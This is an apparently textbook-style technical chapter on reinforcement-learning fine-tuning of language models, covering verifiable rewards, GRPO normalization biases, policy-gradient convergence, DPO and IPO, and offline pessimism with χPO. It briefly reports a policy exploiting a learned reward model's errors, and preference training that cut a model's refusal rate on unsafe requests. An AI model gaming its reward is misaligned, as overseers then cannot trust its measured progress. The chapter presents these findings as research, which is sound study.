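A policy gradient needs only a number for each response, and it makes no difference to the algorithm where the number comes from. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model. For questions with known answers, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one and return 1 or 0, which makes the reward *verifiable*. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) uses exactly this rule, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) likewise rewards only correctness, with no extra points for format. Sampling, baselines and updates stay as they were. (Many such recipes drop the KL penalty, since there is no learned reward model to protect.)

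When a program checks the answers, no reward has to be learned from people, so bounds on the number of human judgments do not apply. Rewards also become comparable across prompts, unlike Bradley–Terry scores. The expected reward on a question is the *pass rate* p, the probability that the policy answers it correctly. But the program scores only what it can test, so a correct answer with faulty reasoning still earns a 1.

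Binary rewards also make it common for all G responses in a group to earn the same reward, in which case every advantage is zero. At a pass rate of p, this happens with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. When the pass rate is 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no right answer, so most of the computation spent on that question provides no signal for updating the policy.

### What dividing by the standard deviation distorts

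With 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation in a large group is close to √(p(1−p)), where p is the question's pass rate. It is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero for very easy or very hard questions, so dividing by it gives those questions extra weight. The multiplier is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this weighting a difficulty bias.

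Dividing the gradient of the pass rate p by √(p(1−p)) gives the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), so with large groups GRPO maximizes the average of that function over questions instead of the average pass rate. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) credits this result to earlier work and derives a version for groups of any size. Raising a pass rate from 90% to 100% adds about three times as much to the new objective as raising one from 50% to 60%. Both objectives increase with p, so they agree on any single question, but they can disagree about an update that helps one question at the expense of another.

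Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the effect of the KL penalty. GRPO divides the reward's gradient but not the penalty's, which is equivalent to multiplying β by the standard deviation. With large groups and an exact KL penalty at β = 1, the toy policy would settle at probabilities of about 0.19, 0.36 and 0.45, instead of the Gibbs policy's 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Halving all the rewards would change the Gibbs policy but not this one.

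Small groups cause further distortions. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per group, normalization keeps only the sign of the reward difference. Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 give the same advantages as scores of 0 and 2, so a tiny error in a reward model can have as much influence as a real difference in quality. The paper also studies rewards with a bonus for diverse answers, where the ideal policy splits its probability between two responses. Normalization shifted the predicted split by up to 0.19, and a 9-billion-parameter model ended within 0.01 of the prediction after training.

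GRPO's second distortion comes from dividing each response's contribution by its length. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one, so training favors long wrong answers over short ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although it is not in PPO's formula.

The same work proposes *Dr. GRPO*, which removes both divisions. In the four-answer example, the advantages become 0.75 and −0.25, which equal RLOO's up to a constant factor. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO matched GRPO's accuracy and made wrong answers much shorter. Researchers had often taken growing response length during GRPO training as a sign that the model was learning to reason, but this result suggests that part of the growth comes from GRPO's formula.

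DAPO, a 2025 variant described in *Reasoning Curriculum*, keeps the standard deviation but averages over all tokens in the group, so a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its own response. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) uses the same average. DAPO also discards groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, and it sets separate upper and lower limits for the clip. A higher upper limit matters mostly for rare tokens. At ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1.

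*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that in the groups that remain after uniform ones are discarded, right answers to very hard questions get advantages that are too low, and right answers to very easy questions get advantages that are too high. For example, if a question has a pass rate of 1% and a group of eight contains one right answer, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of about 2.6, whereas the true mean and standard deviation would give 9.9. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias.

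The bias is less serious than it sounds when advantages are computed without that division. Uniform groups contribute nothing to the gradient, so averaging over all groups gives an unbiased estimate up to a constant factor. If training replaces uniform groups with groups from new questions, hard questions enter the batch less often, but the larger average gradient in their remaining groups exactly compensates. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that, with normalization, the error from finite groups shrinks in proportion to 1/G, but the uneven weighting of questions remains however large the groups are.

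### Convergence with exact gradients

These estimators all approximate the true gradient. But following even the exact gradient might not lead to the best policy, because the expected reward is not a concave function of the logits, and gradient ascent on a non-concave function can stop at a local maximum.

In the bandit case, policy gradient converges to the best possible expected reward if the policy has one logit per response, rewards are between 0 and 1, and gradients are exact. Under these assumptions, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that after t steps the expected reward is within 1/(c²t) of the best possible, where c is the lowest probability that the policy gives the best response at any point during training. They also prove that no rate faster than 1/t is possible in general.

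The constant c explains how training can stall. The best response's logit changes in proportion to π(y)(r(y) − r̄), so it barely moves when π(y) is tiny. Mei and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy converges quickly. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the second-best response's logit at first rises more than four times as fast as the best one's, and the policy moves towards the second-best response. Once that response dominates, the best one is rare and only 0.1 better than average, so progress is very slow. Shang and colleagues' simulated policy stalled on a mediocre response in the same way.

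If training starts with K equally likely responses, the bound becomes 5K²/t. This is 45/t for three responses, but for the 10⁹⁴ possible sentences of twenty tokens it is too large to be useful. A pretrained model is a much better starting point than a uniform policy, provided that good responses are not too rare. If the best response appears once in a million samples, 1/c² is still at least 10¹².

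Convergence can be far slower in problems with many states. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct Markov decision processes in which softmax policy gradient, even with exact gradients and a benign start, needs a number of steps that grows faster than exponentially with 1/(1−γ), the effective length of the task. Their result does not apply to one-shot responses scored as single actions, but it is a reason not to assume that the bandit rate extends to long interactions.

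In practice, training can use only sampled gradients. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that with a small constant learning rate, the policy still converges to the best arm with probability one, because the gradient noise vanishes as the policy concentrates. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this to any constant learning rate. Both results apply as the number of training steps goes to infinity, and the 2024 paper leaves optimal finite-time rates as an open problem.

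### Why regularization speeds convergence

Adding a penalty can make convergence *linear*, meaning each step multiplies the remaining error by a constant below one. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* for the *natural* policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to account for how much each parameter change alters the policy's distribution. They reward randomness in the policy, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy.

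The same algebra works for any reference policy in the bandit case. With learning rate α, one step is

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y)^(1−αβ) · π_β(y)^(αβ),

where π_β is the Gibbs policy. In logarithms, the new policy is a weighted average of the old policy and the Gibbs policy, up to normalization, and each step shrinks the difference between them by a factor of 1 − αβ. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about (1/αβ)·log(1/ε) steps. If αβ = 0.1, the difference falls to 1% in 44 steps. A rare response is no longer a problem, because the update does not multiply its progress by π(y). Without regularization, earlier analysis that Cen and colleagues cite requires on the order of 1/ε steps.

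If α = 1/β, the method reaches the Gibbs policy in one step. But that step is the closed-form solution, which requires the reward of every possible response. The theorem assumes these rewards are known, which leaves out the hardest part of language-model training. Cen and colleagues do show that when the estimated values contain errors, the method converges at the same rate down to a floor proportional to the largest error. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) extends the result to policies built on a limited set of features, again up to an approximation error. The natural gradient is impractical for large networks because computing it exactly requires inverting a matrix with one row per parameter.

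### When all sampled responses earn similar rewards

The ordinary gradient can also be tiny because the rewards barely differ. In the bandit case with one logit per response, its squared length is

Σ_y π(y)² (r(y) − r̄)² ≤ Σ_y π(y) (r(y) − r̄)²,

and the right-hand side is the variance of the reward under the policy. The gradient is therefore never longer than the reward's standard deviation, however bad the average reward is. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a similar bound for neural language models. The gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the standard deviation to the power 2/3, where the constant depends on the response length and the network. PPO's gradient obeys the same bound at the start of each iteration.

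They looked for such prompts in a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using two small language models, GPT-2 and T5. In three datasets, many prompts had poor rewards with almost no variation, and reinforcement learning hardly improved them. Raising the learning rate, making sampling more random or adding an entropy bonus did not solve the problem. Supervised fine-tuning helped, because imitating good answers provides a gradient even when the policy never samples one. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts before reinforcement learning gave 96% of the reward from fine-tuning on all of them.

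GRPO's normalization, which divides by the standard deviation, offsets the shrinking gradient. This helps on a hard question where a checker confirms a rare success. The normalization has no effect when every sampled response fails, and it amplifies noise when small differences in score come from a reward model's errors.

In 2025, Razin and colleagues worked out what this implies for choosing a reward model. They proved that as the variance of the reward model's scores shrinks, the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as that variance to the power −1/3. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores barely differ, like the one described earlier, can therefore take arbitrarily long. Training can be faster with an inaccurate reward model that gives one good response a much higher score than the rest, taking a time inversely proportional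 to that response's starting probability. The proof of this contrast assumes exact gradients and one logit per response.

Their experiments with RLOO on a 2.8-billion-parameter model agree with this. With all scores on a common scale, the variance of a reward model's scores correlated at 0.83, across the models compared, with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data. An average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on some learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward, whose scores varied less. With longer training that advantage faded, and the true reward could start to fall as the policy exploited the learned model's errors.

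The variance also depends on the policy, because it reflects only the responses the policy is likely to give. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models and found that the best reward model differed from one language model to another. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score for every language model, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

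## Direct preference optimization

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on human comparisons, without the reward model or steady supply of new responses that policy gradient methods need. It does this by rearranging the formula for the Gibbs policy to express the reward in terms of the policy.

### Deriving the loss

The Gibbs policy is π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

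r(x, y) = β log( π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The unknown Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two rewards, which is all that the Bradley–Terry model uses:

P(y beats y′ given x) = σ( β log( π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − β log( π_β(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x) ) ).

DPO replaces the unknown π_β with the policy in training, π_θ, and maximizes the likelihood of the observed comparisons. Write h_i for the amount by which training has shifted the log-ratio of the winner to the loser in comparison i:

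h_i = log( π_θ(y_w,i|x_i)/π_ref(y_w,i|x_i) ) − log( π_θ(y_l,i|x_i)/π_ref(y_l,i|x_i) ).

The loss is then

Loss(θ) = − Σ_i log σ( β h_i ).

This is the reward model's loss with an *implicit reward*, β log(π_θ/π_ref), in place of the scalar head's output. In the toy example with β = 1, the Gibbs policy's implicit rewards are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the true rewards 0, 1 and 2 minus log Z ≈ 0.77. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every reward function equals some policy's implicit reward up to a constant for each prompt. These constants make no difference, as with any reward model, so the change of variables loses no generality.

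A gradient step makes the preferred response y_w more likely relative to the rejected response y_l. Pairs that the current rewards order wrongly get the most weight, as they do when fitting a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without this weight could make the language model degenerate. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

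### When DPO equals two-stage training

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that DPO and two-stage training give the same policy under three conditions: the reward model and the policy cover the same set of reward functions, both methods optimize exactly, and the policy class contains the solution to the unrestricted problem. When the two sets of reward functions match, both methods minimize the same loss on the same data over the same set. The implicit reward of the policy π̂ that DPO finds is therefore also the best-fitting reward function, and the Gibbs policy for that reward is π̂ itself. The reinforcement-learning stage then only converts the reward back into π̂. The equivalence holds for any dataset, however small or lopsided.

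The third condition matters because when a restricted policy class excludes the optimal policy, the two methods approximate it differently. Suppose β = 1 and the network in the toy example can only multiply the odds of y2 and y3 against y1 by a common factor e^θ. Two-stage training with the correct reward settles at θ = 1.25, because y2 and y3 are on average 1.25 better than y1 when weighted by the reference policy. Even with unlimited labels, DPO's result depends on which pairs people compared. It settles at θ = 1 if they compared only y1 with y2, and at θ = 2 if they compared only y1 with y3.

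### Responses that nobody compared

If the policy is again unrestricted and the data compare only y1 with y2, then with many labels and β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when π(y2)/π(y1) = 0.5 · e ≈ 1.36. The probability of y3 doesn't appear in the loss, so the policies (0.42, 0.58, 0) and (0.04, 0.06, 0.90) fit the data equally well, although the second is very far from the reference policy. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that the loss controls ratios between responses, not how close each probability stays to its starting value.

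A reward model has no information about y3 either, so two-stage training might seem no better off. The difference is that a reward model with a limited range can be only so wrong. If scores must lie between 0 and 2, the Gibbs policy gives y3 a probability between 0.025 and 0.34, whatever score the reward model happens to assign. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit. The equivalence theorem doesn't apply here, because the two methods no longer cover the same set of reward functions. (Theorems about fixed datasets state the same contrast as a difference in the coverage that each method needs.)

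In practice, DPO starts from the reference policy and changes it gradually, so y3 does not jump to an arbitrary value. Its final value depends on how the network generalizes from the pairs in the data, and the objective has no term to correct a bad one. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution and does not restrain the policy before it gets there.

### Likelihood displacement

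Minimizing the loss can also make a preferred response much less likely, as in the policy (0.04, 0.06, 0.90), where the probability of y2 falls from 0.30 to 0.06. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a drop in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the loss falls during training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds the same drop on test data for both chosen and rejected responses.

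If each response had its own logit, a gradient step on a comparison would raise the winner's logit and lower the loser's by the same amount, so the winner would always become more likely. In a neural network, however, responses share parameters. Suppose training changes one internal number h, and the logits of the one-word answers Yes, No and Never are h, −h and −2h. The gap between No and Never is h, so training the model to prefer No over Never increases h. This lowers the logit of No, lowers that of Never even more, and raises that of Yes.

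Something close to this happens in real models. Razin and colleagues trained three language models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. The probability of the preferred token fell by at least 0.21 in every run. Because there was only one prompt and each answer was one token long, the drop can't be due to conflicting examples or long responses, the causes proposed in earlier explanations.

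Displacement is harmless when the probability moves to equally good responses, such as the same word with a space in front. But when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences to make it refuse unsafe requests more often, its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

Their theory traces displacement to pairs whose two responses have similar representations in the network. They sum the network's hidden representations over the tokens of each response, giving vectors H_w for the preferred response and H_l for the other, and score the pair by H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖². Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals and worked better than adding a supervised term that rewards imitation of the preferred response. The theory makes the simplifying assumption that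 hidden representations can be adjusted freely, but the score also identified the harmful pairs in real datasets.

### Near-certain preferences and IPO

Suppose y2 wins all ten of its comparisons with y1. No finite reward gap fits these data best, and likewise no finite ratio π(y2)/π(y1) minimizes the DPO loss, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty therefore does not affect where training would eventually end.

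Azar, Rowland and colleagues raised this objection in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Two-stage training has the same problem in theory, but in practice a reward model gives finite scores, which the KL penalty then counteracts. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and co-authors observed that DPO loses an important source of regularization by removing the reward model, so it can converge to policies that always give the same answer.

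Their remedy, *identity preference optimization* (IPO), replaces the reward with a win rate. Let w(y) be the probability that y beats a response drawn from a fixed policy. IPO maximizes the average of w minus β times the KL divergence, and the same algebra as before gives an optimal policy proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(w(y)/β). Since w lies between 0 and 1, the ratio between two responses' probabilities can change by a factor of at most e^(1/β). IPO reaches this policy from a fixed dataset by minimizing

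Σ_i ( h_i − 1/(2β) )².

If y2 wins a fraction p of its comparisons with y1, the loss is lowest when training has shifted log(π(y2)/π(y1)) by (2p − 1)/(2β). With β = 1 and a starting ratio π(y2)/π(y1) of 0.5, ten wins out of ten raise the ratio to 0.82 rather than to infinity. The derivation doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model, so w still makes sense when no reward function explains people's preferences.

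Under this limit, the ratio is 0.82, so the policy still gives y1 more often than y2, although y1 lost every comparison. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's margin of 1/(2β) must be large enough to overcome the reference policy's bias toward the losing response, which here requires β below 0.72. A value of β that works well for DPO may therefore be far too large for IPO.

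*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, cites a synthetic bandit experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO could avoid overfitting. But IPO's loss also depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities in each pair, so the probability of y3 remains undetermined. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO as well.

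### How many comparisons each method needs

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two approaches statistically. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences, rewards between 0 and 1 that are linear in d_R features, and exact optimization. Policies are *loglinear*, meaning that their log-probabilities are linear in d_P features before normalization. The measure is the shortfall in expected reward from the best possible policy. Apart from coverage factors, logarithms and the reward given up to the KL penalty, it is of order

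√(d_R/n) for two-stage training, and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

Nika and colleagues conclude that two-stage training does better when there are fewer comparisons than features, which they consider the usual case for large language models, and that DPO does better when comparisons are plentiful. With 4,096 features for both methods, β = 0.1 and all constants equal to 1, DPO's bound becomes smaller than the two-stage bound only after about 410,000 comparisons. At 33,000 comparisons, DPO's bound is 1.24, which is uninformative when no reward exceeds 1.

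The faster rate in n is less of an advantage for DPO than it looks. If the reward and the policy use the same features, the two methods return the same policy by the equivalence theorem, so their actual performance can't differ. A small reward error of size e lowers the KL-regularized objective by only about e²/(2β). Since e² is of order d/n, the loss is of order d/(βn) for both methods.

The penalty also reduces the reward under both methods by an amount proportional to β. In this analysis, two-stage training can nearly eliminate this reduction by setting β close to zero, but DPO's bound grows as β shrinks. The best compromise for DPO is β of order √(d_P/n), which leaves a shortfall of the same order. DPO then improves with n at the same rate as two-stage training, and the comparison depends on the relative sizes of d_P and d_R.

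By that measure, two-stage training normally does at least as well as DPO, because the theorem for DPO requires the policy features to express everything the reward features can, which normally makes d_P at least as large as d_R. If 10 features determine the reward but the policy needs 1,000, DPO needs about 100 times as many comparisons for the same bound. Nika and colleagues expect d_P and d_R to be similar for one-shot responses and further apart in tasks with many steps.

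DPO has the advantage when the reward class doesn't contain the true reward. If the best linear reward is wrong by up to ε_app, the bound for two-stage training gains a term of 2ε_app, which more data can't remove. DPO's additional term is at most that large, and it shrinks towards zero if β falls like 1/√n. But this result requires the loglinear class to contain the optimal regularized policy. Nika and colleagues compare a wrong reward class with a correct policy class, so their result gives no reason to expect DPO to be more robust when the policy class is also wrong.

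### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which two-stage training does better than DPO, although there are reasons to think it should have no advantage. The bounds above depend on the number of features, but in a real system the reward model and the policy usually share the same architecture and starting checkpoint. The reward model also learns from the same comparisons as DPO, and sampling more responses from the policy adds no new human judgments.

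They compared offline DPO with a two-stage method on summarizing Reddit posts, using language models from the open Pythia family. Both methods used the same fine-tuned checkpoint, preference data, DPO optimizer and settings. For the two-stage method, they trained a reward model on the preference data, drew 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and ran DPO on the pair with the highest and lowest scores (a form of online DPO). GPT-4o judged the results across three training seeds. The two-stage method had the higher win rate, and its lead stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points when they varied the amount of preference data. Training with the reward model also improved a policy that offline DPO had already trained on the same comparisons.

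This test is better controlled than a comparison of DPO with PPO, where the result depends on how well researchers tuned each algorithm. Its result conflicts with the early finding that DPO matches PPO. Swamy and colleagues tuned offline DPO until it scored well above earlier published results, so a weak baseline doesn't explain the conflict.

They explain the gap by arguing that judging is easier than producing. In their maze example, a learner can recognize a successful route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one it has to know the right direction at every junction. Similarly, a reward model scores a finished summary, while a policy has to assign each next word a probability that reflects everything that could follow it. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model can be accurate when the policy is not. Reinforcement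 learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

Several results fit this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Ordinary reward models trained with the same data and base network as DPO also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the second stage barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra samples merely make optimization easier.

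If this explanation is right, the gap should also vanish when judging is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this first with two-word summaries, which leave almost no sequence to plan, and the advantage of two-stage training shrank to about 1 percentage point. They then scored full summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a reference summary appear in the output in the right order. A judge of ROUGE-L has to know the reference text, so it could write the summary itself. Two-stage training brought no improvement on this task, even though the policy had not reached its ceiling, since a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

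Both tests came out as predicted, but each result has another possible explanation. Two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement by any method, and GPT-4o both wrote and ranked them. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model has no access to the reference summaries for new prompts, so it may have been too inaccurate to help. A stronger test would vary the difficulty of judging while holding the reward model's accuracy fixed. The theory also predicts that the gap will close once there are enough comparisons to determine the policy directly, but it did not begin to close over the dataset sizes tested.

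## Guarantees when the preference data are fixed

DPO and two-stage training usually learn from comparisons that people made before training began. Such a dataset contains many comparisons for some responses and few or none for others, and training adds no more. An algorithm's guarantees therefore depend on how it treats the responses it has little information about.

### Why maximizing a fitted reward fails

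Suppose the toy example has a fourth response, y4, with a true reward of 0, which the reference policy gives once in a thousand tries. Suppose also that y4 appears only once in a dataset of a few hundred comparisons, against y2, and wins. The probability of that win is σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. Because y4 never loses a comparison in the data, maximum likelihood pushes its fitted reward to the highest value the reward model allows. If that limit is 3, y4 scores one point more than y3, and the policy that maximizes the fitted reward always gives y4.

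If ten rare responses of this kind are each compared once with y2, the chance that at least one of them wins is 96%, and a language model can produce far more than ten. Each error barely changes the average error over the dataset, but maximization selects the highest scores, which are often errors where data are scarce.

More data of the same kind does not always help. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example of four responses whose rewards are linear in three features, where the true weights are θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

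| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

In an example from Zhu and colleagues, people compare a1 with a2 n − 1 times and a2 with a3 once. In 27% of datasets, a2 wins that single comparison, although a3's true reward is higher by 1. The fit then makes the first weight as large as the limit on θ allows (about 1.36 in this example), which gives a1 and a2 the highest scores. A policy that chooses either of them loses at least 1 compared with always choosing a4. The other n − 1 comparisons can't correct the mistake, because a1 and a2 have the same first feature. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n, and for large n it is about 0.27.

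### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Their remedy is *pessimism*, which means scoring each policy by the lowest value that the data leave plausible. The algorithm first fits θ̂ by maximum likelihood. It then considers every θ whose data-weighted distance from θ̂ is at most f, where f is the estimator's error bound from earlier and shrinks like √(d/n). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ* is among them. The lowest value that any of these θ gives to a policy π is

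V_low(π) = θ̂·u − f · √( uᵀ (Σ_D + λI)⁻¹ u ),

where u is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus a fixed vector v. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest V_low. Subtracting v is necessary because comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so the algorithm has to measure each policy against some baseline. Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common feature vector in the data.

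With a3 as the baseline in the counterexample, the vector u for a4 is (0, 1, 0), which is the difference between the feature vectors of a1 and a2. The n − 1 comparisons of those two responses therefore measure a4's advantage over a3 precisely, although nobody compared a4 with anything. For a1 and a2, u includes the first feature, which only one comparison tested. The square root grows like √n and cancels the decrease in f, so the deduction stays large even as n grows. With high probability, a1 and a2 get scores no higher than their true rewards of −0.9 and −1, and the algorithm avoids them.

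The proof splits the shortfall from a target policy π* into three differences:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V_low(π*)] + [V_low(π*) − V_low(π̂)] + [V_low(π̂) − V(π̂)].

(Here V leaves out the baseline's reward, which is the same for both policies.) The second difference is never positive, because π̂ has the highest V_low. The third is not positive either, provided that θ* is among the plausible weights. Only the first remains, and it gives the bound

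V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2f · √( u*ᵀ (Σ_D + λI)⁻¹ u* ),

where u* belongs to the target policy. If an algorithm instead maximizes θ̂·u, the third difference becomes the amount by which the fit overrates the chosen policy. That could be any policy, so bounding the error requires data about all of them.

The pessimistic bound is close to the best possible. No algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below the order of Λ√(d/n) on every problem where the square root is at most Λ, and the pessimistic bound matches this limit apart from constants and the factor for large reward gaps.

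For a neural network, however, searching all the plausible reward functions is impractical. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains a term that does not vanish as the data grow. They suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT already supplies some pessimism, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

### Covering one policy or all of them

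Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this penalty is too weak. They measure how well samples from the reference policy cover a policy π by

C(π) = E_π[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

the average of the probability ratio whose maximum served as the coverage measure earlier. A guarantee needs only *single-policy coverage* if its error depends on C(π*) for the target policy alone. It needs *all-policy coverage* if the error depends on the largest C(π) of any policy in the class. (Most papers say "concentrability" instead of coverage.)

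For a policy that always gives the same response, C is one over that response's probability under the reference policy. C is 10 for always answering y3 and 1,000 for always answering y4. All-policy coverage is unrealistic for an unrestricted language model. Among N possible responses, at least one has a probability of 1/N or less, so the largest C is at least N. For a twenty-token sentence, N is about 10⁹⁴.

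The bound under single-policy coverage also holds for every target policy at once. If the data don't cover the best policy, the learned policy still does nearly as well as the best policy the data do cover. It also can't be much worse than the reference policy, for which C = 1.

According to Huang and colleagues, algorithms without pessimism, including PPO with a KL penalty and DPO, generally need all-policy coverage. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO and IPO can reach the optimal policy only if the data cover every policy. But two-stage training with KL-penalized PPO needs only what they call local coverage, meaning that the data cover the policies within some KL divergence of the reference policy.

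The reason is that two-stage training samples from the policy to measure and penalize its actual divergence from the reference policy. DPO does not do this for responses that nobody compared, and Song and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of its policy from the reference can be infinite. They propose *hybrid preference optimization* (HyPO), which keeps DPO's loss on the comparisons but also samples responses from the current policy to estimate and penalize the divergence. These samples need no human labels.

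Local coverage is a weaker requirement, but it can still be demanding. A policy with a small KL divergence from the reference policy can still produce a particular response many thousands of times as often as the reference policy does. Song and colleagues note that this ratio can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence.

### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Suppose a policy gives one response 10% of the time when the reference policy gives it once in a million tries, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its KL divergence is only about 1.06, because the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Always answering y3 in the toy example has a KL divergence of 2.30, so it gets a larger KL penalty. But C is only 10 for always answering y3, while it is about 10,000 for the first policy, which relies on a rare response whose estimated reward is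 almost pure guesswork.

C is the relevant quantity because it determines how errors carry over from one policy to another. Let e(x, y) be the error of the fitted reward, and let s² be its mean square on responses from the reference policy. The average error on responses from π satisfies

E_π|e| = E_ref[ (π/π_ref) · |e| ] ≤ s · √C(π),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Suppose the objective subtracts βC(π) as a penalty. Whatever the value of C, s√C − βC is at most s²/(4β), so the penalized score can't overrate any policy by more than that. The penalty thus acts as pessimism without anyone having to compute a set of plausible reward functions.

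The *χ²-divergence* (chi-squared divergence) between the two policies equals (C − 1)/2. Huang and colleagues add this divergence to the KL penalty with the same weight β. We can calculate the effect in the toy example if the fitted rewards of y1 to y4 are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that only y4's is wrong.

| Penalty | β | Probability of y4 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.01 |
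| KL | 0.38 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| KL + χ² | 0.1 | 0.017 | 1.78 |
| KL + χ² | 0.05 | 0.029 | 1.94 |

The best β for the KL penalty alone is 0.38. With a smaller β, the policy gives y4 too often, and with a larger one it stays too close to the reference policy and gives y3 too rarely. The mixed penalty allows a much smaller β because it heavily penalizes very large probability ratios.

### χPO

The mixed penalty also has a DPO-style shortcut. As with the Gibbs policy, one can solve for the reward in terms of the optimal policy. Writing z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the implicit reward changes from β log z to

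β (z + log z).

*χ²-preference optimization* (χPO) puts this expression into DPO's loss and changes little else, except that it clips the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards to twice the reward range, since larger differences can't be real. The loss still needs the log z term because a χ² penalty alone can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, which makes the formula for the reward invalid. Any positive weight on that term gives the same guarantee.

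When the ratio z is large, it dominates log z, so a response's probability grows roughly linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. If rewards span a range R_max, the optimal policy under the mixed penalty multiplies a response's probability by at most about 1 + R_max/β. Under the KL penalty alone, the limit is about e^(R_max/β). With a range of 3 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 31 and 10¹³.

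The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, comparisons of responses drawn from the reference policy, a policy class Π that contains the optimal policy under the mixed penalty, and a limit M on the gaps between implicit rewards. Define

s² = M² e^(4R_max) log(|Π|/δ) / n.

Then with probability at least 1 − δ, up to constants and for every target policy π*,

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ s·√C(π*) + β·C(π*) + s²/β.

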